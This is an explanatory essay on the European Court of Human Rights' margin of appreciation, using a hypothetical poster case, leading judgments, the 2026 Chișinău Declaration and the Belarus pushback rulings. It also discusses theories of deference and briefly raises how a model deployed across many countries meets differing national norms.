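# The margin of appreciation: what an AI system should do where human rights courts leave the answer to states

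## The Convention, the Court and the room left to states

The margin of appreciation is the room that the European Court of Human Rights leaves a state to decide for itself how it limits or secures a right. The phrase is a literal translation of the French *marge d'appréciation*, in which "appreciation" means assessment. Judges apply it most readily in cases about religion, morals and security, where European countries have long differed. In such a case the Court may hold that a country was free to ban something, even though a neighbour is equally free to allow it.

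The rights come from the Council of Europe's *Convention for the Protection of Human Rights and Fundamental Freedoms* (1950), better known as the European Convention on Human Rights (the Convention). It took effect in 1953 and binds the Council's 46 member states. The Council is separate from the European Union, though every EU country belongs to both. Russia ceased to be a party to the Convention in September 2022. The Court sits in Strasbourg and has one judge for each state. Small panels decide most cases, and a Grand Chamber of 17 judges decides the most important.

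Anyone who claims that one of these states has violated their rights can apply to the Court, whatever their nationality, once they have tried the courts at home. States can also bring cases against each other. Every complaint must be against a state, so nobody can sue a newspaper, an employer or a software company in Strasbourg. A state that loses must repair the harm as far as it can and prevent the same violation from happening to someone else. Preventing further violations often leads to a change in the law, according to the European Court of Human Rights' introductory brochure, *The European Convention on Human Rights* (2022).

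### Absolute and qualified rights

Article 3 of the Convention bans torture and inhuman or degrading treatment, with no exceptions. Article 15 lets a state suspend some of its obligations in a war or another emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but not this ban. Lawyers call such a right absolute.

Articles 8 to 11 protect what are called qualified rights, covering private life, religion, expression and assembly. The first paragraph of each article grants the right, and the second sets the conditions under which a state may limit it. Most arguments about the margin of appreciation concern these rights.

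The line between the two groups is not sharp. Article 9 allows a state to limit how people manifest a religion, but not the belief itself. The right to liberty has a closed list of exceptions instead of a general test. The Court's brochure counts the right to life as absolute, although Article 2 allows for deaths that result from force "absolutely necessary" to defend someone from violence. States also have some latitude under the absolute rights, though none to torture. *Affording States a Margin of Appreciation*, a scholarly comparison of the European and Inter-American human rights courts, cites a case in which the Court let states choose how to protect people from ill-treatment by other private persons.

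### Four questions about a poster

Suppose Marta, a printer in one of the 46 states, puts a poster in her shop window showing the town's patron saint cheating at cards. It is the week of the saint's feast. A court fines her 300 euros under a statute against gross insults to religious belief. She appeals, loses at every level and applies to Strasbourg under Article 10, which protects freedom of expression. The Court works through four questions in order.

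It begins with whether the state interfered with her right. It plainly did, since a public authority penalised her for something she expressed. If Marta's landlord had asked her to take the poster down, there would ordinarily have been no state interference. The poster still falls within Article 10 even though it upset people. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Handyside v. the United Kingdom* (1976), a case about a book for schoolchildren, that the article covers ideas that "offend, shock or disturb" as well as those that people welcome.

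Next, the fine needs a basis in law. The Council of Europe's *The European Convention on Human Rights and The European Social Charter*, an online handbook on what two human rights treaties require when AI is used, sets out the conditions: the public must have access to the law, people must be able to foresee how it may affect them, and there must be safeguards against arbitrary use. If the mayor had fined Marta because the poster annoyed him, without a statute that allowed it, she would win at this point and the Court would not need to go further.

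The judges then turn to the aim of the limit. Article 10 lists the aims that can justify one, among them national security, public safety, the prevention of disorder, the protection of health or morals, and the protection of the rights of others. The government would point to the rights of believers and perhaps to public order during the feast. The list is broad enough that a government can usually find an aim that fits. Marta could reply that the stated aim is a pretext and that the real reason was, say, her campaign against the mayor. The Court would then look at her evidence.

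The remaining question, which decides most cases of this kind, is whether the fine was "necessary in a democratic society". In *Handyside* the Court held that "necessary" is less strict than "indispensable" but stricter than words such as "useful" or "reasonable". The state has to show a pressing social need. The penalty must be proportionate to the aim, meaning that it suits the aim and burdens Marta no more than the aim justifies. The national courts must also have given "relevant and sufficient" reasons.

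A limit on a right does not always have to use the least restrictive means, though the Council of Europe's handbook says it must. The *CDDH Report on the First Effects of Protocol No. 15* (2025), a review by the Council of Europe's Steering Committee for Human Rights, recounts a 2013 case on political advertising. The central question for the Court was whether the legislature had acted within its margin, even if it could have reached its aim by other means.

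Latitude enters mainly at this last step. The national authorities first assess whether there is a pressing social need, and the Court reviews that assessment without starting afresh. Suppose the national judges found that the poster, in that week and on that street, caused real hurt to believers, and that they kept the fine low because they took Marta's satirical purpose seriously. If the margin is wide, the Court asks whether an acceptable view of the facts and a fair weighing of the interests support their conclusion. If it is narrow, the Court demands stronger reasons and does more of the weighing itself. The width of the margin can therefore determine whether the Court finds that the same 300 euro fine for the same poster is a violation. That width depends on several things, including whether the laws of the member states have converged on a shared approach, which the Court calls European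 consensus.

A state can lose even when the Court grants it a wide margin. *Affording States a Margin of Appreciation* points to many judgments in which the Court found that the state had overstepped such a margin, usually because the measure was disproportionate. A year in prison for depicting the saint playing cards would be much harder to defend than the fine.

There is some dispute about whether the margin belongs inside the necessity test. Lemmens (2018), in *The Margin of Appreciation in the ECtHR's Case Law*, argues that a court should settle how strictly it will review a measure before reviewing it, though he concedes that this is an ideal courts do not necessarily follow. States also get latitude at the step before the necessity test, because in *Handyside* the Court thought national authorities better placed to judge both what morals require and whether a restriction is necessary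 to meet those requirements. For Marta's purposes the order makes little difference, since on either account the dispute is over how strictly the judges will examine the state's reasons.

### From Cyprus to the preamble

The idea began with emergencies. In May 1956 Greece complained that British laws and administrative practices in Cyprus, then a British colony, violated the Convention. The Court had no judges yet, so the complaint went to the European Commission of Human Rights, which examined applications under the system that the present full-time Court replaced in 1998. Britain had invoked Article 15 to suspend some of its obligations. In its *Decision of the Commission on the admissibility of the Application* (1956), the Commission agreed to hear the case and held that the effect of the suspension was a matter for the merits.

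The Commission had to consider how far an outside body should second-guess a government's response to an emergency. The European Court of Human Rights' page on the case, *Greece v. United Kingdom (I) (no. 176/56)*, dates the Commission's report to 26 September 1958. The idea that a government keeps some discretion over what an emergency requires, under international supervision, goes back to this dispute.

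The idea spread from emergencies to the rest of the Convention. According to Lemmens, the term had appeared in earlier cases, but the Court developed it in *Handyside*, where it applied the idea to a state's limit on expression to protect morals. In 1997 Judge De Meyer urged his colleagues to banish what he called a "hackneyed phrase", because he thought that under it states could do anything the Court did not consider incompatible with human rights, and so it added nothing, but the Court kept using it. Lemmens observes that when critics later accused the Court of reading the Convention too expansively and overriding local diversity, it responded partly by stressing its subsidiary role.

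Subsidiarity is the principle that national authorities protect rights first and the Court supervises them. In April 2012 the member states met in Brighton to discuss reform of the Court and agreed to write both subsidiarity and the margin of appreciation into the Convention. According to Human Rights House, the original plan was to put them in the main text, but the conference settled on the preamble. The British legal charity JUSTICE and other non-governmental organisations regretted even the reference in the preamble, and they urged governments in JUSTICE's *Protocol 15 to the European Convention on Human Rights* not to let the change weaken protection.

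Protocol 15, which amended the Convention, opened for signature in June 2013 and took effect on 1 August 2021. In its new recital, the states affirm that they have the primary responsibility to secure the Convention's rights and that they "enjoy a margin of appreciation" in doing so, subject to the Court's supervision. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to Protocol No. 15* (2013) presents the recital as a way to make existing doctrine more visible, consistent with the Court's case law. It also gives the standard justification that a country's own authorities can, in principle, judge local needs and conditions better than an international court.

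The early evidence suggests that the amendment changed little. The Steering Committee's 2025 review drew on a search of 26,775 judgments from 2000 to 2024 and found that about 3,776, or one in seven, mentioned subsidiarity or the margin. Mentions peaked in 2014 and 2015, well before the protocol took effect, and did not rise afterwards. The Court had referred to the new recital in only about 23 judgments and 7 decisions. The committee acknowledges that a word count cannot measure how deferential the judges were, but it also read the cases and concluded that the core of the Court's review is the same as it was before 2021.

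### What a finding of no violation settles

If Marta loses, the Court has decided that her state did not break the Convention by fining her. The state may then keep its statute or repeal it. Under Article 10, expression "may be subject to" restrictions, so states are permitted but not required to impose them. Article 53 prevents anyone from reading the Convention as a limit on the wider freedoms that a country's own law provides. The Court stated in *Handyside* that Article 10 never compels a state to restrict expression. Most member states had let the book in that case circulate. The Court did not treat their choice as proof that England had breached the Convention, or suggest that they should have followed England.

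So a finding of no violation permits a state to restrict, but the judges need not have formed a view on whether the restriction is right or wise. The ruling is still some evidence in the restriction's favour, since Marta's government has satisfied an outside court that its law was clear, its aim legitimate and its reasons sufficient, and many restrictions would fail that test. However, the wider the margin, the less of the weighing the judges did themselves, and the weaker the ruling is as evidence that the fine is right or wise.

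The judgment also does not change the legal position of other private speakers. Under Article 46, a final judgment binds the state that was a party to the case. A second printer still has to obey the national statute where it applies. If he hangs up Marta's poster, he risks the same fine. If his own poster is merely irreverent and the statute covers only gross insults, he may display it, and the Strasbourg ruling does not oblige him to hold back. He might still decide not to display it, out of kindness or to keep his customers, but he would have to defend that decision on those grounds.

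The Convention does, however, sometimes require a state to protect people from each other, under what the Council of Europe handbook calls positive obligations. To carry out such a duty, a state may have to restrict what a private person or a company does, and the remark in *Handyside* is too sweeping if it is read as ruling this out. Even so, the duty falls on the state, and the company normally encounters it as national law.

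### One model in many countries

A company that offers an AI system to the public is in much the same position as the second printer, except that nobody there writes the answers one by one. The developer, the company that trains the language model, first teaches it to predict text using an enormous body of writing, and the languages and opinions in that writing influence what it produces. The developer then trains it further on answers that people or other models have written or rated as desirable, which teaches it, among other things, what to refuse. Developers often also write rules for the behaviour they want and use them in training or testing. An operator, the business or public body that builds a service on the model, then adds instructions that the model receives with each conversation, and perhaps a filter on inputs or outputs. Finally, the user makes a request in a particular language,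 sometimes with a hint of where they live. A country's norms can enter at any of these points, by design or by accident. What the developer trains into a model tends to reach users everywhere, whereas an operator can give different instructions in each country.

Suppose Marta asks a chatbot to draw the saint at the card table and write a caption. Someone across the border, where no law protects saints from ridicule, sends the same request to the same model. The developer can learn from Marta's case that her country's statute is compatible with the Convention, but not what the model should do for the user across the border, or whether it should refuse Marta a gentler joke that the statute does not cover. The Court left such choices to states, each deciding for its own territory. The model has to respond in all of those territories, and the courts have given no single answer for it to follow.

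## What makes national latitude wide or narrow

If Marta's poster had shown the mayor cheating at cards instead of the saint, she would probably have won in Strasbourg. The fine, the shop window and the Article 10 claim would be the same, but the Court leaves states little room to punish mockery of politicians and much more to protect religious feeling.

### The right, the aim and the subject of the speech

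In *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), the Grand Chamber held that the width of the margin depends on which right is at stake, how much it matters to the person, how the state interfered and for what purpose. The margin is narrower when a case touches an intimate part of someone's life or identity, and wider when European states disagree about how important an interest is or how best to protect it. British police had kept the fingerprints and DNA of an eleven-year-old acquitted of attempted robbery and of a man whose prosecution for harassment had been dropped. Both considerations favoured a narrow margin. DNA is among the most personal kinds of information, and England, Wales and Northern Ireland were alone in Europe in letting police keep it indefinitely from anyone, of any age, suspected of a recordable offence. The Court found a violation of the right to private life.

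The aim of a restriction can matter as much as the right it limits. Three years after *Handyside*, the United Kingdom asked for the same latitude in *Sunday Times v. the United Kingdom* (1979). To protect the authority of the courts, English judges had stopped the newspaper from publishing an article on thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, while families were still claiming compensation. The European Court found a violation by 11 votes to 9. It reasoned that this aim is far more objective than the protection of morals and that European laws on it had much in common. An international judge can therefore more easily review restrictions that pursue this aim.

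The Court usually gives states more latitude on national security. In *Leander v. Sweden* (1987), a man lost a job at a naval museum because of a secret police file he was not allowed to read. The Court gave Sweden a wide margin in choosing how to protect its security, then concentrated on whether Swedish law had enough safeguards against abuse of the files, and found that it did.

In speech cases, the width of the margin often depends on what the speech is about. Austrian courts had fined the journalist Peter Lingens for accusing the Chancellor of "the basest opportunism". In *Lingens v. Austria* (1986), the Court found that this violated his freedom of expression, because politicians knowingly expose themselves to scrutiny and have to tolerate more of it than other people. In *Wingrove v. the United Kingdom* (1996), which concerned a film about a saint, the Court said there was little scope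 for restricting political debate, but that states had a wider margin for speech liable to offend people's deepest convictions about morals or, especially, religion.

These factors can conflict. *Dudgeon v. the United Kingdom* (1981) concerned a Northern Irish law that criminalized sex between consenting men. The government relied on the protection of morals, which normally widens the margin, but the law interfered with one of the most intimate parts of private life. The Court gave more weight to the intimacy and demanded particularly serious reasons, which the government could not supply. The Court has no formula for such conflicts, so lawyers can often predict which factors the judges will discuss but not the result.

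### Counting the laws of other states

The Court compares national laws to find out whether a European consensus exists. Its research staff often prepare a survey for important cases, and governments and campaign groups submit their own. The judges also consider Council of Europe recommendations and treaties, sometimes including treaties the state in question has not ratified. They have never fixed how many states must agree for a consensus to exist.

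Two cases about transgender people show how much room this leaves. In *Sheffield and Horsham v. the United Kingdom* (1998), the British organisation Liberty gave the Court a survey of 37 countries. Only four, including the United Kingdom, allowed no change to a person's birth certificate after gender reassignment. The applicants still lost. The Court found no common European approach because states had not agreed on what recognition should mean for marriage, parenthood or data protection. In *Christine Goodwin v. the United Kingdom* (2002), the Court gave less weight to the lack of a common approach and more to a continuing international trend towards recognition, and it ruled unanimously for the applicant.

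Critics conclude that counting laws is imprecise. The answer depends heavily on the question. In Liberty's survey, most states agreed that people should be able to change a birth certificate, but they disagreed on some of what followed from it. The same would happen with Marta's poster. Suppose 30 of the 46 states have a law against insulting religion, but only eight have fined anyone under it in the past 20 years. A judge who counts laws would find broad support for Marta's fine, while one who counts the states that have imposed fines would find her country unusual.

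A more basic objection is that a person's right should not depend on what most states do. The applicants in 1998 suffered much the same treatment as Christine Goodwin in 2002, and it is hard to see why a change of attitude in other countries should have made it a violation. Human rights also exist partly to protect people whom majorities neglect. Eyal Benvenisti (1999), in *Margin of Appreciation, Consensus, and Universal Standards*, argued that minorities lose most when the Court looks for consensus, because they have little influence over the national laws it compares.

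In *European Consensus and the Legitimacy of the European Court of Human Rights* (2015), Kanstantsin Dzehtsiarou defends the method as a presumption that good reasons can rebut. On this view, judges whom voters did not choose need some basis for change other than their own moral opinions, and it is reasonable to use laws already in force across much of the continent. Those laws show that a solution works in practice, and states are more likely to accept a judgment that requires them to catch up with their neighbours. The Court sometimes departs from what a count of national laws would suggest. In *A, B and C v. Ireland* (2010), it recognised that most states allowed abortion on wider grounds than Ireland did, but still left Ireland a wide margin. In *Hirst v. the United Kingdom (No. 2)* (2005), it found a blanket ban on voting by convicted prisoners unlawful, and held that the absence of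 a common European approach could not settle the question.

Dzehtsiarou's reply fairly answers the claim that consensus replaces moral reasoning altogether. It answers the charge of imprecision less well, because a presumption makes the law predictable only if people can tell in advance when it applies. In *A, B and C*, the Court set the consensus aside in the state's favour, which also weakens the hope that the method will protect minorities.

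### Emergencies and the detention of suspects

When its security is at stake, a state can ask for more than a wide margin by using the emergency clause in Article 15 to suspend some of its obligations. Lawyers call this derogation. The state may go only as far as the situation strictly requires, must respect its other duties under international law, and must tell the Council of Europe's Secretary General what it is doing and why. It cannot suspend the bans on torture, slavery and retroactive punishment, or the right to life, except for deaths from lawful acts of war.

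The Court has to review both the state's decision that there is an emergency and its decision that the emergency justifies the measures. It deferred heavily on both in *Ireland v. the United Kingdom* (1978). From August 1971 the authorities in Northern Ireland had interned people without trial in response to the violence of the Irish Republican Army (IRA) and others. The Court held that each state must first judge for itself whether an emergency threatens it and how far to go in response, because national authorities are in "direct and continuous contact with the pressing needs of the moment". Nobody in the case disputed the emergency. The judges declined to decide whether internment was the wisest way to fight terrorism, and accepted that the government could reasonably consider it necessary. They also rejected Ireland's complaint of discrimination, although the authorities had interned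 no Protestant loyalists until February 1973.

This latitude did not extend to Article 3. Security forces had hooded 14 detainees, made them stand against a wall for hours, subjected them to continuous noise, and deprived them of sleep and food. The Court called this inhuman and degrading treatment, though not torture, and no emergency could excuse it.

*A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009) arose from another Article 3 limit, this one on deportation. In *Chahal v. the United Kingdom* (1996), the Court had held that a state may not deport anyone, however dangerous, to a country where they face a real risk of torture or similar treatment. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the British government therefore had foreign terrorism suspects whom it could not deport and believed it could not put on trial. Parliament let the Home Secretary detain them indefinitely, and the government derogated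 from the right to liberty. British citizens under similar suspicion remained free.

The detainees argued that there was no emergency, and pointed out that no other European state had derogated because of al-Qaeda. The Grand Chamber disagreed. It reasoned that each government is responsible for the safety of its own people and did not have to wait for an attack to act. An emergency also does not have to be short, as the long conflict in Northern Ireland had shown. But the Court found the measures disproportionate because they discriminated against foreigners without justification. The threat came from British citizens as well, and if the state could contain dangerous citizens without locking them up indefinitely, it needed a good reason to treat foreigners differently. The government suggested that detaining British Muslims would cause more resentment than detaining foreign ones, but the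 Court found no evidence for this.

The results differed partly because of what national judges had done. In 2004 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, had already ruled that the detention was disproportionate. The government argued in Strasbourg that its own judges had given it too little latitude. The Grand Chamber replied that the margin of appreciation governs relations between the Court and a state, and does not apply in the same way between a government and its national courts. Deference to national authorities therefore helped the detainees in 2009, because the most careful national decision was in their favour.

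Governments have rarely lost a dispute over whether an emergency existed. The best-known exception dates from 1969, when the European Commission of Human Rights rejected the Greek military regime's claim that a communist threat had justified its seizure of emergency powers. The Court has accepted most later claims of an emergency, so it constrains governments mainly by reviewing whether their measures were strictly required.

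### The Chișinău Declaration

Governments have also sought more latitude by political means. In May 2025, nine of them complained in an open letter that the Court's reading of the Convention limited their choices on migration. On 15 May 2026, ministers of all 46 member states adopted the Chișinău Declaration in Moldova. The Solicitors Journal's *The Chișinău Political Declaration* calls the Declaration's opening "markedly warmer" than the 2025 letter, but adds that its final recital stresses the balance between individual rights and the general interest.

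Much of what the ministers wrote about latitude is familiar. Paragraph 4 of the full text, which the immigration-law service EIN reproduces in *New Council of Europe declaration clarifies ECHR interpretation*, repeats the argument from local knowledge that accompanied Protocol 15. The ministers also welcome the "continuing further development" of the margin of appreciation. In paragraph 5 they accept that some provisions of the Convention allow "a range of different but legitimate solutions". They add that where national courts have weighed the interests under the Court's own criteria, the Court generally needs strong reasons to replace their assessment with its own.

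Paragraphs 32 and 33 apply this to people whom a state wants to expel as a threat to public order or national security. The authorities have a wide margin on national security, and the Court should give significant weight to their judgment, above all that of the national courts. If it overrules them, the ministers want it to explain its reasons fully and show that it understands national legal traditions, including what a long prison sentence indicates about the seriousness of an offence.

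None of this binds the Court. In *The Chișinău Declaration*, written for the charity JUSTICE, Needleman (2026) points out that the declaration neither amends the Convention nor creates enforceable obligations, though it may carry political weight. In *The Chisinau Declaration on the ECHR and Migration*, the British Institute of International and Comparative Law (BIICL) expects states to cite the declaration when they argue before the Court.

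Thym (2026) argues in *The Chișinău Declaration* that the declaration can be read in two ways. It may simply continue the status quo, since most of its language comes from existing judgments and it contains no request to overturn any. Or it may be a request for subtle rebalancing, in which the Court keeps the main lines of its case law but gives more weight to the state, particularly in prominent cases. The text supports both readings, sometimes within the same paragraph. Thym adds that some governments may want more, in which case the declaration would only postpone a larger clash.

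Paragraph 21 may contain the most novel invitation, as it encourages states to "develop and clarify domestic frameworks" for expulsion. Thym reads this as a probable call for legislation. A parliament could decide in advance how to weigh family life against a criminal conviction, and leave judges little or no room to consider the individual. He thinks this might suit Article 8, because the right to family life already requires a balance and could allow different solutions in different countries. It fits Article 3 badly because, in his view, the Court has to define inhuman treatment uniformly for all member states, although national courts may assess the facts.

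United Nations experts were more critical. They warned that a "potentially excessive margin of appreciation" must not be used to excuse measures that violate the Convention and weaken the Court's oversight (Cakirtekin, 2026, *UN experts raise concerns over Council of Europe migration declaration*). They also objected to a passage on Article 3 in which the ministers warn against "unnecessary constraints" on expulsion, replying that those constraints make the ban absolute in practice. Their warning has less force against paragraphs 4 and 5, which mostly restate existing doctrine, than against any attempt to extend the same latitude to Article 3.

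### Pushbacks from Belarus

The Grand Chamber faced that problem on 24 November 2026, when it decided three cases about people whom Poland, Latvia and Lithuania had sent back to Belarus without examining their requests for protection. The Belarusian authorities had encouraged or forced migrants to cross the border to destabilise neighbouring countries, a practice the European Court of Human Rights calls the instrumentalisation of migration. The Court's notice *Grand Chamber delivery* (2026) describes the applicants as a group of Afghans who alleged they had been stranded in a camp on the Polish border, a group of Iraqi Kurds at the Latvian border, and four Cubans who repeatedly crossed into Lithuania.

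Latvia had declared a state of emergency in its border regions under its own law, according to *Landmark hearings at the Grand Chamber* by Doughty Street Chambers, a group of barristers. A national emergency of this kind is not a derogation under the Convention. *The Grand Chamber's Instrumentalisation Judgments*, an essay on European Law Blog, notes that none of the three states derogated under Article 15, and that a derogation could not have applied to Article 3.

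The Court's press release, *Responding to realities of instrumentalisation of migration at Belarus border* (2026), sets out the new approach. States may control entry and even close their borders completely, but they may not send anyone to a country if there are substantial grounds for believing that the person faces a real risk of treatment contrary to Article 3 there. Under earlier case law, a state that returned asylum seekers to a third country without examining their claims had to check whether they would have access to an adequate asylum procedure there. The Grand Chamber dropped that requirement for returns to a state that is instrumentalising migrants.

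Instead, border authorities must identify people who are particularly at risk. Some are clearly vulnerable because of age, illness or disability. Others have specific grounds for claiming that return would clearly expose them to a real and immediate threat to life or risk of serious ill-treatment. People who claim a specific danger must produce whatever evidence the circumstances reasonably allow, and the Court has said it will consider valid reasons for any gaps.

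Under this test the judges unanimously found a violation for the children at the Latvian border and the family members with them, but none for the other adults. They also unanimously found that Poland had violated one Afghan man's rights by removing him while an urgent order from the Court was in force. The Cubans lost on Article 3 by 11 votes to 6, but won on their detention. Kurier Wileński's *Litwa mówi o historycznym osiągnięciu. Jest wyrok EPTC ws. kryzysu* (2026) reports that the Court found Lithuania had wrongly detained them automatically for six months without individual decisions, and ordered it to pay each of them 15,000 euros.

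The Court itself defined what Article 3 requires before a removal and applied the same definition to all three countries, so the Lithuanian result did not rest on a wide margin for security. Had the Court treated Article 3 like a qualified right, it would have asked whether Latvia had struck a fair balance between securing its border and keeping the children safe, and Latvia could have argued that the threat from Belarus was grave enough to justify sending them back. A neighbouring state facing the same tactics may protect more people than this definition requires, but not fewer. Thym had predicted in June that the cases would depend on what the article demands, not on whether a state could justify an interference.

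The definition may still be wrong. *Nur ausnahmsweise statt absolut* (Schmalz 2026) calls the narrower reading legally questionable and predicts disastrous consequences. *On Instrumentalizing Migration* (Heri 2026) examines how the Court uses vulnerability to separate people who receive an individual assessment from those who do not, and notes that Lithuania later recognised the Cubans as refugees. The essay on European Law Blog goes further and calls the approach a de facto derogation. It accepts that the judges did not openly balance safety against security, but argues that they let the security threat determine how closely a state must look for danger. The Cubans said that they had asked for asylum each time Lithuania returned them, six times in ten days. The Court held that even if they had, the requests alone did not establish an individual risk.

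The strength of this criticism depends partly on who decides that instrumentalisation is taking place. The Court defined the term, but a post on European Law Blog criticises it for not explaining who makes the finding, on what evidence, or when the situation ends. If judges examine those facts strictly, Article 3 has a uniform meaning, though a narrower one than before in this setting. If they defer to the government as heavily as the Court did over the emergency in Northern Ireland, a state could reduce its duties under an absolute right largely on its own assessment of the threat.

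## Two kinds of reason for deferring to a state

When the Court rules that a state stayed within its margin of appreciation, it may mean that the state respected the right. It may also mean that an international court should not be the one to decide whether the state did. The applicant loses either way, but others can learn different things from the two rulings.

### Crucifixes in Italian classrooms

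In 2002 Soile Lautsi and her husband asked their sons' state school, near Padua, to take the crucifixes off its classroom walls. The governors refused, and the Italian administrative courts sided with them. In Strasbourg, Lautsi relied mainly on Article 2 of Protocol No. 1 to the Convention, which requires a state to respect parents' religious and philosophical convictions when it educates their children. In 2009 a panel of seven judges unanimously found a violation. Ten other states then intervened in support of Italy, and in *Lautsi v. Italy* (2011) the Grand Chamber found no violation, by 15 votes to 2.

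Some of the court's reasons concerned the crucifix. The judges called it an "essentially passive symbol" and thought it could not influence pupils as much as lessons or prayers. Italian schools did not combine it with compulsory teaching about Christianity, pupils could wear headscarves, and Lautsi was still free to bring up her sons according to her own convictions.

Other reasons concerned who should decide. The Court said that it was in principle for Italy to decide whether to keep such a tradition, and that European states had no common approach to religious symbols in state schools. Italy's highest courts disagreed about what the crucifix meant, and the Grand Chamber declined to take sides. Giulio Itzcovich, a legal scholar who analysed the judgment in 2013, finds that it rests almost entirely on the margin of appreciation.

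### Letsas's two concepts

The legal philosopher George Letsas argued in "Two Concepts of the Margin of Appreciation" (2006) that the Court uses "margin of appreciation" for two different conclusions. Under the substantive concept, the applicant did not have the human right she claimed. Under the structural concept, the Court will not review the substance of the national authorities' decision. Oddný Mjöll Arnardóttir examines both concepts in "Rethinking the Two Margins of Appreciation" (2016) before proposing her own.

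The substantive concept applies when the Court reviews a limit on a right. Its main idea, according to Letsas, is that most Convention rights are not absolute and have to be balanced against public interests. Applied to *Lautsi*, it means that parents have a right to respect for their convictions but no right to a classroom without religious symbols, so Italy may hang the crucifix. France may also leave the wall bare without violating the right, but this needs a separate reason, because an act can be permitted while its opposite is forbidden. The reason is that no Catholic parent has a right to a crucifix in a state school.

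The structural concept applies when the Court holds back because national authorities are "better placed". Letsas associated it with politically sensitive questions, such as whether there is an emergency, and with questions on which European states have no consensus. On this reading, the Grand Chamber found only that the Court should not decide whether the crucifix respected Lautsi's convictions, so its ruling would be correct even if Italy were violating the right.

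The judgment supports both readings. The remark about a passive symbol is substantive, because it is about how the crucifix affects children. But the judges also said they had no evidence of whether a religious symbol on a wall influences pupils, so nobody could reasonably assert that it did or did not. They could therefore hardly conclude that the crucifix was harmless. They gave Italy the benefit of the doubt, and the reason for giving it to the state instead of the family has to be structural.

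Ajevski (2014), in *Unstable Identities*, traces this mixture to two views of what the Court is. Sir Nicolas Bratza, then its president, told British parliamentarians in 2012 that it had essentially the same role as national judges, which was to interpret and apply the rights. Some of the parliamentarians saw it as an international body outside their constitution that answered neither to Parliament nor to voters. A judge who holds Bratza's view asks whether the national authorities struck the right balance between the individual and the public, whereas one who holds the other view asks how closely an international body should supervise a sovereign state.

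### When a right allows several answers

A substantive reason for deference comes from the right itself. In *Lautsi* the argument would run as follows:

1. The right requires the state to respect parents' convictions, and in particular not to indoctrinate their children.
2. More than one way of furnishing a classroom meets that requirement.
3. A crucifix on the wall, in the conditions of Italian schools, is one of them.
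4. Italy has therefore not violated the right, and a state that bans crucifixes need not have violated it either.

How many arrangements satisfy the requirement depends largely on how demanding it is. The seven judges of 2009 read the right as a duty of religious neutrality in state schools, which would rule out a crucifix. The Grand Chamber read it as forbidding indoctrination, and an object on a wall is much less likely to amount to that. On the Grand Chamber's reading, it is hard to deny that several arrangements are acceptable. But the claim about Italian schools is partly factual, so the lack of evidence about pupils weakens the argument.

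If the argument succeeds, the Court has worked out what the right requires and found that Italy complied, without deferring to anyone. Letsas saw this as part of the problem with the doctrine, because the term "margin of appreciation" adds nothing to the moral argument about what the right protects, and judges can use it in place of that argument.

### Democracy, local knowledge and common practice

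Andrew Legg defends the doctrine in *The Margin of Appreciation in International Human Rights Law* (2012). He separates reasons about the merits of a case from reasons for giving weight to somebody else's judgment of the merits. A man's chest pain is a reason for him to see a doctor, while the fact that his sister is a cardiologist is a reason to listen to her opinion of it. Legg thinks the Court has three reasons to give weight to a state's judgment: democratic legitimacy, expertise and the common practice of states. In his view only these make up the margin, while the nature of the right and the kind of case matter as part of the merits.

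The argument from democracy has three premises:

1. People reasonably disagree about how to weigh a right against other interests.
2. Where they do, the people who will live under a rule should have a say in it.
3. A national parliament gives them that say, and an international court does not.

People reasonably disagree about crucifixes, though not about torture. Giving people a say in the rules they live under is a good principle for most legislation, but it is less decisive when the complaint comes from someone the majority has outvoted. A rule also has a parliament's authority only if the parliament decided on it. The Italian rule on crucifixes rested on regulations that Mussolini's government issued in the 1920s, not on a vote of the republic's parliament. So democratic legitimacy, often the most attractive reason for deference, was a rather weak reason to defer to Italy in *Lautsi*.

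The argument from expertise is about the chance of a correct answer:

1. Whether a restriction is necessary depends on facts about a particular society.
2. National authorities know those facts better than judges in Strasbourg.
3. Whoever knows the facts better is more likely to judge correctly.

Many restrictions depend on local facts, though the meaning of a right does not. National authorities know more than the Court about some questions but not others. Italian officials surely knew better than the Court how families near Padua see a crucifix, but they had no special knowledge of whether it influences an eleven-year-old. Tsarapatsanis (2015), in *The Margin of Appreciation Doctrine*, treats who knows more as an empirical question and complains that hardly anyone has compared the abilities of the Court with those of parliaments, ministries and national judges. He finds the case for deference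 most plausible in economic and social policy. Better knowledge also helps only if the authority uses it fairly, and a government defending its own rule has an interest in the answer.

Common practice, as Legg presents it, draws its force from the consent on which treaties depend:

1. States owe only what they have agreed to.
2. A practice that most of them share is evidence of what they now accept.
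3. Where they share none, the Court has no such evidence for imposing a single rule.

But the states also agreed, in Article 32 of the Convention, that the Court would decide questions of interpretation, so they consented to some answers that they could not foresee and may dislike. A shared practice is evidence of what they accept, though counting states raises the same problems as it did over birth certificates. The lack of a shared practice is weaker evidence. When the Grand Chamber surveyed national laws in *Lautsi*, it found that a few states forbade religious symbols in state schools, a few required them in at least some schools, and most had no specific rule. That gives a cautious court a reason to leave the question to states, but it doesn't show whether a crucifix respects the convictions of an atheist parent.

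Judges also have a reason to defer that they seldom state: the Court has no police and depends on governments to carry out its judgments, so it may want to choose its confrontations. Paul (2016), in *Governing from the Margins*, suspects that the Court uses the margin as an "escape valve" in controversial cases and preserves respect that it can draw on later, which he regards as a kind of bad faith. In *Lautsi*, a smaller panel unanimously found a violation, ten governments intervened, and a larger panel reversed the decision. This sequence fits his suspicion but does not prove it, because larger panels often disagree with smaller ones for ordinary legal reasons. Even if Paul is right, such restraint may protect more people in the long run. But the reason for deferring would then be the Court's survival, and Lautsi could fairly object that this had nothing to do with her sons.

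### Arnardóttir's line between the merits and everything else

Arnardóttir thinks Letsas and Legg each miss part of what the Court does. She studied its most important judgments from January 2006 to April 2015 and found no clear difference in kind between the cases Letsas called structural and those he called substantive. In both, the judges usually weighed everything together, though more leniently when the subject was politically or morally sensitive. Reasons for listening to a state also sometimes stop the Court from reaching its own view, whereas Legg holds that they only add weight.

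She therefore sorts the reasons by whether they concern the merits of the case. Her normative margin covers the Court's own assessment of the merits, including the type of right and the interests it protects. Her systemic margin covers deference to another body for reasons outside the merits, such as that body's competence or the care with which it decided. The systemic question logically comes first, since a court has to settle whether to decide the matter itself before it assesses the merits.

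Most cases involve both kinds of reason. In *Dogru v. France* (2008), the Court upheld the expulsion of a girl who would not take off her headscarf for physical education. The judges gave a systemic reason, that national authorities were best placed to assess the situation, and a normative one, that religious symbols at school could put pressure on other pupils. Arnardóttir calls this partial deference.

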